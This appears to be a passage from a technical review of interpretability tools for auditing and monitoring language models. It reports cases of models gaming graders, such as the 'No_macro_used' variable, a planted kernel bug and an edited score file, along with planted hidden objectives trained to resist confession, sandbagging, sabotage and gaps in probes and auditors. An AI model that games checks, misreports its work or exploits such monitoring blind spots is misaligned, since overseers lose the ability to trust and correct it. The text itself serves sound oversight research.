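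Under the single-positive rule, a small error rate per description becomes a much larger one per transcript. If one description in a thousand wrongly suggested a test, the rule would flag about 5% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If one in a hundred did, it would flag 39%. The researchers therefore also ran the measurement on 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. They took 4% as the approximate noise level, though with so few sessions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%.

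On 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA flagged more than 5% of transcripts for suspicion of a test. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Only on the blackmail test did the model voice this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts.

Some of the flagged descriptions are weaker evidence of suspicion than others. The grader counted "this is a safety evaluation context", but it also counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a well-known set of science questions. A model can recognise the style of an exam question without suspecting a test. This matters most for the nine evaluations that measured ability, many of which use public benchmarks.

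### Raising and lowering the suspicion

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is in a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to strengthen or weaken that belief and checked whether the NLA's readings changed accordingly.

The researchers first steered the model by taking the difference between its activations for a prompt that announced a test and for a matched prompt that did not, then adding or subtracting that difference at every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, adding it raised the share of flagged transcripts and subtracting it lowered the share, including on two question sets where the model never mentioned a test.

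They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Neither check is conclusive. The rewriting removed the exam format from the text, so an NLA that only described the format would have shown the same drop. Steering avoids that problem because the prompts stay the same, but it shows that the NLA can detect a suspicion the researchers added, which may be easier to read than one that arises naturally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions; a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20%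 of the time.

A simpler method is to ask the model afterwards, as the UK institute did. But the model can then reread the conversation and notice clues it had not connected at the time, and a deceptive model could lie. The describing model sees one activation, not the conversation, so the researchers expect it to add less of its own inference, though they acknowledge it could still add some.

### The blackmail test

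On the blackmail test, the NLA found less awareness than the model voiced, partly because of sampling. The replies ran to thousands of tokens, and the remark about a test took up only a small part of each. If it took up 1%, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it about 60% of the time.

But sampling explains only part of this. When the researchers looked at tokens right next to such remarks, the descriptions did not mention a test either. So the NLA can miss a suspicion even while the model is expressing it, and a transcript with no flags is weak evidence that the model was unaware of the test.

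*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a stronger experiment on the same kind of scenario, using the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, including "simulation" and "benchmark", from the middle layers. The share of replies in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 replies to 13.

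The model still declined in 167 of the 180, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its own situation. So its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test, but recognising it evidently made some difference. The list of words also included general ones such as "scenario" and "experiment", so the edit may have removed more than the suspicion. The unaltered model stated its suspicion in most replies, so the experiment is better evidence that the awareness affects behaviour than that the lens can detect unstated awareness.

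### Reliable themes and invented details

NLA descriptions regularly contain confabulations, which are false details stated as fact. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model extract each claim it could check against the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the claims ranged from the general (the text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty) to the specific (it mentions a particular king or contains a particular quotation).

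General claims were true more often than specific ones. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one named a real Korean chronicle that the passage did not mention. Variance explained improved during training, but the share of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got worse.

The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it came up at several of them. A systematic error would come up repeatedly too, so checking for repetition works best for catching details that the NLA invents at random.

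They also tried using the rebuilding model as a check, by deleting one claim at a time from a description and measuring how much worse the rebuilt activation became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to judge any single claim. Deleting a false claim related to the text did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one. That fits the objection about King Jungjong, because it suggests that some false claims help identify the activation.

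The claims discussed so far are about the text, so anyone can check them by reading it. The claims that matter for oversight are about the model's thoughts, and there is no text to compare them with. For example, during training, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to write a script without macros. It used one anyway and added a line setting a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA described the model as thinking about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it. The model hadn't written any of this, so the description is plausible but could be a confabulation.

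The researchers treat such a description as a hypothesis and test it by other means. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided early on that the user was really a Russian speaker. The team suspected a fault in the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

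In another case, the researchers gave the model a tool for running code and rigged it to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, and tracing with sparse autoencoder features supported this. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch rather than planned to hide it. In a similar transcript, the J-lens listed "hiding" before the tool returned its wrong result, but the word probably came from the system prompt, which had described tool calls as private.

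Editing a description gives a more direct test. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that contained a formula rewarding even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took NLA descriptions from the token at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and rebuilt activations from both versions. Adding the difference to the model's activation at that token made odd answers much more likely, and had a larger effect than adding a random direction. The researchers had added nothing about giving an odd answer, so the edit seems to have changed how the model represented the reward.

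This supports the reading, but as with other steering, a direction that stands for a penalty might change the answer even if the original description was wrong about what the model was thinking. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. In a similar test, they edited a description to change the model's planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked about half the time.

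### Readers that answer questions

An overseer cannot choose what an NLA mentions. An overseer with a specific worry may prefer an activation oracle, a language model that receives activations and a question about them, such as whether the model that produced them thinks it is being tested. Researchers train oracles on activations and questions whose answers they already know, for instance because a system prompt gave the model a certain role.

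A question can lead an oracle to invent an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned some of their describing models into oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by ten percentage points. When they asked one oracle about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, its output was a confident explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also lists invented and vague answers among the main problems. The paper's four changes to the training made oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

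Results also depend on the layer. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B had to name a word that the model was hiding. It was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the model, and 41% with activations from three-quarters of the way through.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained a reader for one purpose, listing all the instructions that a model has been given. PRISM reads activations from the last 128 tokens of a reply by Qwen3.5-9B and produces a bulleted list. A judge model compares the list with the true instructions, and the reward for training is

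reward = share of instructions recovered − 0.4 × share of bullets invented − length penalty

Suppose a list of five bullets recovers four of six instructions and invents one. The reward is 0.67 − 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.59, with no length penalty for a list of that size. Omissions count for more than inventions because a person can notice an invented instruction and check it, while a missed covert instruction leaves no trace.

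On 1,000 new prompts, PRISM recovered 76.7% of the instructions, and only 2.0% of its bullets were invented. The table shows the share recovered for each kind of prompt. The last column is for GPT-5.5, which received the text of the reply but no activations.

| Kind of prompt | PRISM | PRISM, prompt blocked | Activation oracle | GPT-5.5, reply only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 97.7% | 93.0% | 89.8% | 91.9% |
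| Rules on role, style or format | 76.1% | 48.1% | 39.8% | 44.4% |
| Covert goal | 64.6% | 32.8% | 41.7% | 46.1% |
| Injected instruction | 68.5% | 41.2% | 42.9% | 53.6% |
| Average | 76.7% | 53.8% | 53.6% | 59.0% |

For the column marked "prompt blocked", the researchers kept the reply the same but stopped its tokens from drawing on the prompt while they recorded the activations. PRISM then did worse than GPT-5.5 on covert goals and injected instructions, so its advantage on those prompts seems to come from information that the activations carry over from the prompt. The reply alone doesn't reveal this information, but an overseer who has the prompt can read it there. The comparison is rough because PRISM was not trained on activations recorded this way.

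PRISM also lists instructions that the model isn't following. On a benchmark of deceptive instructions, Qwen complied with only 9 of 300 prompts, but PRISM still recovered 87.1% of the deceptive instructions. The 2.0% figure is somewhat generous, because the judge accepted any bullet that the prompt or the reply supported, even one that anyone could guess from the reply.

### A reader with a blind spot

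Bersia and Gaintseva found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (July 2026) that training a reader on the model it will inspect can backfire. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", while giving hints about it. They then trained one oracle on the activations of each copy, and another on those of the original model, which had no secret word.

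For the copies trained only on this game, the oracle built on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles built on a copy with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those built on a copy with the same secret only 35%. On a model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

Linear probes on the oracle's own late layers could still identify the word the model was hiding with accuracy well above chance. When the researchers undid the oracle's training only in layers 18 to 23, it became more likely to name the word. A plausible explanation is that the word was present in every activation the oracle trained on but was almost never relevant to the answers, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

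The effect was much smaller for copies trained to refuse all questions about the word, and every oracle did poorly on these copies. The study also covers only one model family and an artificial secret. Still, a reader trained on an earlier version of a model is worth including when an overseer suspects that training has given the model a hidden concern.

### Showing which concepts an answer used

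One way to guard against a reader's habits is to give it only information that a person can inspect. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, took this approach in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025). An encoder reduces each activation of Llama-3.1-8B to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts, and a language model answers questions from those concepts alone. The encoder isn't given the questions, so it can't tailor the concepts to them.

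In one test, the researchers asked Llama for a prime number that it could not work out, and gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used any shortcuts, Llama usually made up a clever method. The decoder tended to report the shortcut, and it got better at this with more training. It was also the best of the methods they compared at detecting that Llama was about to give dangerous instructions disguised as part of a dream, but it succeeded only half the time.

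The list of concepts makes the decoder's surprising answers easier to check. For example, Llama often outputs that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When the researchers asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about besides numbers, its answers mentioned dates or times in about 30% of cases, and date-related concepts were among the strongest in over 90%. Earlier work independently supports this answer, having found that suppressing date-related neurons in Llama corrects the mistake.

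Another example is less convincing. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's output cited legal liability about half the time. A concept described as legal was active in 48 of 50 cases. But its description lists full stops first and also includes formal contexts and references to future events, so the concept may be active on a lot of ordinary text.

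Restricting the decoder can also make it less effective. Giving it the full activations more than tripled its success rate on one type of jailbreak. Training on more text helped little beyond about 100 million tokens.

### Whether readers know more than the transcript

A reader is a capable language model, so if it can work out from an activation what the text said, it can answer many questions from its own knowledge without learning anything about the model it is supposed to read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the methods that came before NLAs. One standard test consists of questions about facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. A reader trained to answer questions about Llama's activations was right 64% of the time on average, the same as Llama when it was given only the text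 and the question.

They then trained a model on biographies of fictional people, with invented countries, foods and games. Neither method recovered any of these facts from the model's activations. When they instead trained the reading model on the facts, it correctly described people the other model had never encountered, on up to 45% of questions for some attributes, so it was evidently reporting its own knowledge. The facts may also have been hard for any method to read. In a related experiment, a linear probe was right only 18% to 38% of the time, with no more than ten options to choose from.

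Tests with hidden words give a better result. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs trained only on the original models to altered models that each hid a different word. When three models with different secret words processed the same prompt, the NLA gave three different answers, which it could not have done from the prompt alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and had an NLA describe the difference. The NLA recovered the secret word for most of the models.

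NLAs can therefore recover information that is not in the text. But a suspicion that varies with the prompt is harder to detect than a word that training has fixed in a model's activations. To test this harder case, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its reply whenever it took a prompt to be an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The symbol shows which prompts the model took to be tests.

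The model's use of the symbol depended strongly on what the researchers told it. On a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of replies by default and in 94% when the researchers announced an evaluation in the system prompt. When they wrote there that this was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset. Without either statement, the model used the symbol mostly in response to exam-like formats, including on nearly every question of one multiple-choice benchmark.

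The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared, using readers built for the original model. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four datasets, the best J-lens measure 0.72 and the best activation oracle reading 0.63. The J-lens measure ranged from 0.82 on ordinary user conversations to 0.52, close to guessing, on a set of prompts written to trigger evaluation awareness. The three were selected as the best of 10 probes, 22 lens measures and 18 oracle readings, so one chosen in advance would probably score lower.

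One of the probes shows that a direction can influence a model's output and still be no better than chance as a detector. Steering with its direction raised the use of the symbol on the harmful requests from 5% to 41%, but the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.49 when used for detection.

The test has weaknesses. The model learned to produce the symbol in training, and its use of the symbol depended much more on whether a question looked like an exam than on any suspicion about why someone had sent a harmful request. That suspicion is the kind of awareness that matters most in safety tests. The readers might also have done better if the researchers had adapted them to the retrained model. The test did not include NLAs, so the evidence that they can detect unspoken awareness comes mainly from Anthropic's own steering and rewriting experiments.

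## A planted objective: what auditors found with incomplete tools

Nobody can check a description of a model's unspoken thoughts against the thoughts themselves. Researchers can instead plant an objective in a model and test whether people who haven't been told the objective can find it. The best-studied case is a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its objective is to get high scores from reward models, which rate a chat model's replies during training as a stand-in for human raters.

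### Fifty-two invented biases

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the researchers added invented documents to the model's pretraining text. The documents described a study, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that had found 52 biases shared by all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide the reason.

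Such a model is trained to act on 47 of the biases but only reads about the other five. If it exploits those five too, it is probably connecting its behaviour with what it read, which suggests that it has an objective rather than 47 separate habits. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with somewhat different training. Rewarding the model for acting on most of the biases also made it act more often on the five left out of that training.

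They then trained their copy to resist questioning. Before that, it would tell users who asked that its odd habits came from biases identified by researchers at Oxford. Afterwards, an automated interrogator almost never got it to admit to these biases, even when the interrogator was told what they were.

In a natural case, such as Claude Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in Russian, researchers may be able to confirm an explanation, but they don't have a full list of what there was to find. When they plant an objective, they know what an audit should find and can check what it missed. They can also count false alarms on a comparison model without the objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, gives this as the main reason for using models with planted behaviour, but warns that the behaviour may not resemble what real models do.

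### Three teams out of four

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and Marks and colleagues report that three of them found it. The game included both access to the model's internals and access limited to prompting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that success in the earlier audits depended crucially on access to the training data.

Unusual prompts also drew information out of the model. When Marks and colleagues had it write the user's next message instead of its own reply, 1.2% of the samples revealed something about reward-model biases. When they had it continue a third-person text about an assistant with strange habits, 11.4% did. At those rates, a hundred user messages would contain at least one clue about 70% of the time, and a hundred third-person texts would almost certainly contain one. Neither method worked on the Llama copy after it was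 trained not to confess.

Sparse autoencoders were one of several methods in the auditing game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. But the autoencoder's training text had included the invented documents, which supplied many examples of the concept.

In later tests, automated auditors could succeed with a dictionary trained on the same data as the model with the planted objective, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first kind of dictionary may be little more than a complicated way to search for the incriminating documents.

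Ordinary dictionaries did slightly better on the Llama copy. In the replication, researchers used a dictionary that had not been trained on the documents and found a feature that fired when the model quoted a country's population, added needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It also fired on mentions of the Oxford study in the invented documents. However, in the original Llama the feature responded mainly to chemistry and technology, so its usual description would not have revealed the objective. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they were unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor who didn't.

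### The idea behind the chocolate

Human auditors can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built an automated investigator that could talk to the model with the planted objective, analyse its training data and inspect its features. In one run, the investigator used the model's internals to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking it.

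A single agent run found the objective 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on an early idea, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one success about 75% of the time, so part of the difficulty seems to be recognising the right answer among the wrong ones. Both rates may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic had also used this model to develop the agent.

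Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder for the planted model on general text that contained none of the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. To win, the auditor had to do more than list odd habits in its report; it had to establish that the planted model knew those habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

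The sparse autoencoder gave the auditor features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The autoencoder didn't reliably raise the success rate in any combination of tools.

With the NLA, the auditor could find the objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and read descriptions of activations across the reply. Some described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". These descriptions came most often from the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. In a separate check on nine prompts, some descriptions mentioned the Oxford study, even for general audit questions.

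The NLA didn't help the auditor find significantly more of the model's habits. It was also unnecessary when the auditor could search only the pretraining text, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost at once. Auditors did worse when they could also search the data from later training, and here the NLA did help. They seemed to assume that misbehaviour starts in later training, so they mostly searched that data instead of the pretraining text.

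The 13% and 42% from 2025 are not a baseline for these results, because the later audit used a different auditor model and different software around it. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit to evidence from the model's internals, which they thought the old rules had undervalued. The change was reasonable, but it favours tools that read activations. Comparisons between tools within the 2026 audit are safer.

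| Method | Text used to build it | Result on the planted model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, earlier audits | Included the invented documents | Auditors could find the objective |
| Sparse autoencoder, 2026 audit | General text | Single habits, such as chocolate |
| NLA just before the midpoint | General text | The idea of exploiting reward-model biases |
| NLA two-thirds of the way through | General text | Single habits |
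| J-lens | General text | The words "reward" and "bias" |
| Logit lens | None | Neither word |

### A reader at the wrong depth

The successful NLA read a layer just before the model's midpoint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose that layer because Lindsey and colleagues had earlier found a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Lindsey and colleagues had not found the feature in later layers either.

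A plausible explanation is that the model represents the idea of a reward-model bias in its middle layers, uses it to determine what to add to the reply, and represents only the addition by the later layers. The J-lens showed a similar order on the question about the colour of Mars, where "Mars" appeared before "red".

The layer effect also gives some reason to trust the successful reading. An NLA starts as a copy of the model it reads, so this one inherited what the model had learned about the invented study and could have mentioned reward models whenever it encountered a recipe. But the later-layer NLAs mentioned individual biases without mentioning reward models, which suggests that the successful NLA was responding to something in the activations.

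The result is less reassuring for an audit of a new model, because no previous study would show which layer to read. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated on Opus 4.6 and two Haiku models all read about two-thirds of the way through the model, where the planted objective could not be found. They could have missed an objective that Opus 4.6 represented only in earlier layers. Reading several layers would reduce this risk, but each layer needs its own NLA.

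The choice of layer also mattered in the test of the "rabbit" rhyme. Replacing the real activation with one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers made it at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

### "Reward" and "bias" on a multiplication question

The J-lens, which lists words an activation makes the model more likely to say, takes little enough computation to apply at every middle layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies it to the model with the planted objective at the start of its replies and counts how often "reward" or "bias" appears among the top 25 words. These words appeared when the model was asked for a banana bread recipe, about itself, and even "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison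 model without the objective.

This is good evidence that the lens detects something the training planted. But the researchers chose the two words already knowing the objective. An auditor would have seen them in a list that was mostly words such as "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot". The two words would have been a useful lead, but not enough to identify the objective. And if they appear even during arithmetic, their presence can't show that the objective influenced a particular reply.

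In another planted case, Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. On ordinary coding requests, the lens listed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as the reply began. Many of these words already appeared before the reinforcement learning, so the lens may partly reflect what the model had read. The words became more frequent after reinforcement learning and less frequent after safety training, so the lens also responded to later training.

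The same team also gave the J-lens to an automated investigator and compared it with an NLA and a sparse autoencoder. This test used six transcripts from Opus 4.6, not the planted model. The investigator had to assess 18 claims about what the model was representing, and a judge model scored each answer out of ten for correctness and evidence. The J-lens did about as well as the NLA on four transcripts. It did worse on the Russian reply (6.0 against 9.9) and on a request for an odd number where the system prompt rewarded even ones (4.5 against 10.0). Overall, it did modestly better than the sparse autoencoder.

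The answers counted as correct came from the earlier NLA study, which gives NLAs an advantage. One claim was that Opus 4.6 represented the user as Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka. The J-lens showed no Russian words that early, so the investigator rejected the claim and lost points. The rejection would have been right if the NLA had invented the detail.

### A good reading may not help the auditor

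*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on a much larger set of planted behaviours. It used 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a run counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without reading any activations. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them as plain text, and the investigator received the results.

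Tools that used the model's internals helped mainly with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The success rate on these models rose from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% across five such tools, two of which steered the model instead of reading its activations. Models trained on example conversations showed almost no gain. Activation oracles were among the better tools, while sparse autoencoders and the logit lens added little on any kind of model.

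Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools gave accurate clues when tested alone but didn't improve the investigator's results. The investigator used them too little, couldn't separate the clues from the noise, or failed to turn a clue into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator might do better. Still, a tool's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it will help an audit, particularly when simple prompting already finds many of the behaviours.

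### Audits of real models

The clearest success on a real model is still the investigation of language switching in early versions of Opus 4.6, where the team used NLA descriptions to find training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the English prompt.

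The auditors used the descriptions to decide where to look, then confirmed their suspicion independently with the faulty examples in the training data. The descriptions therefore did not need to be accurate in detail. An auditor without access to the training data would have had only the suspicion.

In the Claude Mythos Preview case, an NLA described an attempt to mislead a grader about a forbidden macro, but nobody found a separate record of the motive to confirm it. The code itself looks suspicious, because a variable called "No_macro_used" makes sense mainly as a message to whoever checks the script. The NLA added that the model supposedly thought the checker was a grader. This reading is believable because the example comes from a training transcript, where grading was a real possibility.

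J-lens readings from the audit of Opus 4.6 have a similar role. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens when the model changed its plan, and "fake" appeared when it wrote that it would add the bug. In another transcript, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false figures. The misconduct is visible in the transcripts alone, but the readings are evidence that the model represented its actions as deceptive, which makes an honest mistake less likely.

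In one case, a lens reading helped explain a puzzling transcript from Claude Opus 4.5. An auditing agent gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and described made-up research progress. The text alone was consistent with the model concealing bad news about its developer. But the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, so the model apparently took them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through planted text. That explains why it left the results out, but not why it made up research progress.

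Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in its release audits, including the one for Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Whether planted objectives are easier to read

A planted objective comes from concentrated training on one subject, which may leave unusually strong traces in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours and subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered one. The difference often revealed the subject of the training, even on unrelated text. These traces were far stronger than those left by ordinary chat training, and the paper concludes that they are probably also stronger than those realistic training would produce.

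Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters by planting three harmless quirks in small models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that nearly all versions of a model showed it about equally often. The success of activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens still varied widely between versions.

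One of the seven methods mixed the quirk into the data from the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw would arise. This method often produced the models that were hardest to read, though quirks were even harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's replies. No other method made quirks consistently easy or hard to find, so a tool's score on a single model with a planted quirk may depend heavily on the training method.

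The reward-model objective may also be easy to read because the model learned it from documents that named the idea and explained it at length. NLAs and the J-lens report concepts in words, so they are well suited to an objective the model learned from a written description. A model that came to please its grader through trial and error might have no comparable phrase for what it was doing. *AuditBench* found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples, which is consistent with this explanation.

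Planted behaviour is not always easy to find, however. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which auditors had to tell two models that deliberately underperformed from three that did not. Using deception probes and methods that need no access to the models' internals, they classified one of the five correctly, when coin flips would average two and a half. They tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when they already knew the answers. Some features looked like weak evidence of deliberate errors, but the team remained divided on whether these would have helped during the game.

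Concealment probably accounts for some of the difference between audits. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's audit process on models trained to sabotage the company without hiding it. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of the two harmless models.

The tools performed poorly in the most direct test on natural behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of odd model behaviours that nobody had planted, mostly in response to real users' prompts. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were called "a" and "b". An agent then predicted whether a given edit to a prompt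 would change the behaviour. An edit counted as having an effect if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if it moved the rate by 15 or less.

Agents given activation oracles, NLAs or sparse autoencoders did no better than an agent that read only the transcript. This result held for two audited models and for agents from three companies. The tools changed the agents' predictions, but hurt about as often as they helped. Their output nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, NLA descriptions stated that this part of the prompt caused it in only 0.6% of cases.

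This is a serious result, but the task put the tools at a disadvantage compared with an audit. The cause was usually something in the prompt, which the agent could already see, whereas a hidden objective appears nowhere in the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues also barred the agent from running its own experiments, since one experiment would have given it the answer. In the language-switching case, the readings were useful because the researchers could then check them. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against treating a reading as an explanation than against using it to decide what to investigate.

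## Monitoring live use with readings that miss things

A monitor on live traffic has to classify every conversation while it is still going on, whereas an auditor can spend days following up a suspicious reading. Nearly all of the conversations are harmless. Developers use probes for this, mostly to catch misuse such as requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research newsletter, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now run systems in which a probe screens the traffic before any of it reaches a stronger checker.

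Misuse is easier to study than deception because people can usually label a harmful request by reading it. Researchers can therefore measure a misuse monitor's recall, at least for the kinds of misuse they have collected examples of.

### The cost of reading every token

A probe adds very little computation because it reads activations the model already computes to write its reply. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which studied probes on Llama 3.3 70B, uses this advantage by combining probes with checkers that need more computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculate that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate checking model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues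 found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025) that a linear probe can match a checker 2% of the size of the model it protects.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) take far too much compute to monitor live use. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* points out that they generate hundreds of tokens to interpret a single activation.

The delay a probe adds in live use includes more than the time its arithmetic takes. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this delay in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. Their probe has about 350,000 adjustable numbers and reads one layer of Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The system holds back each token until the probe has scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing the model's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8% and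 the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but added the cost of that processor.

### Prompts of a million tokens

A probe scores each token, and the monitor has to turn all those scores into one decision. Averaging them can hide a short harmful request in a long text or a brief lie in a long reply. Acting on the highest score makes false alarms more likely as the text gets longer. If a harmless token triggers the alarm once in a million times, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of a million tokens has a 63% chance.

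Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into both problems at Google DeepMind. They built probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash activations to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on very long ones, including harmless prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
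|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by learned relevance | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The last row is the probe that the team selected for further experiments. For every stretch of ten tokens, it takes a weighted average of the scores, then keeps the highest average it finds:

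score = max over t of [ Σ αⱼvⱼ ÷ Σ αⱼ ], where j runs over the ten tokens ending at t

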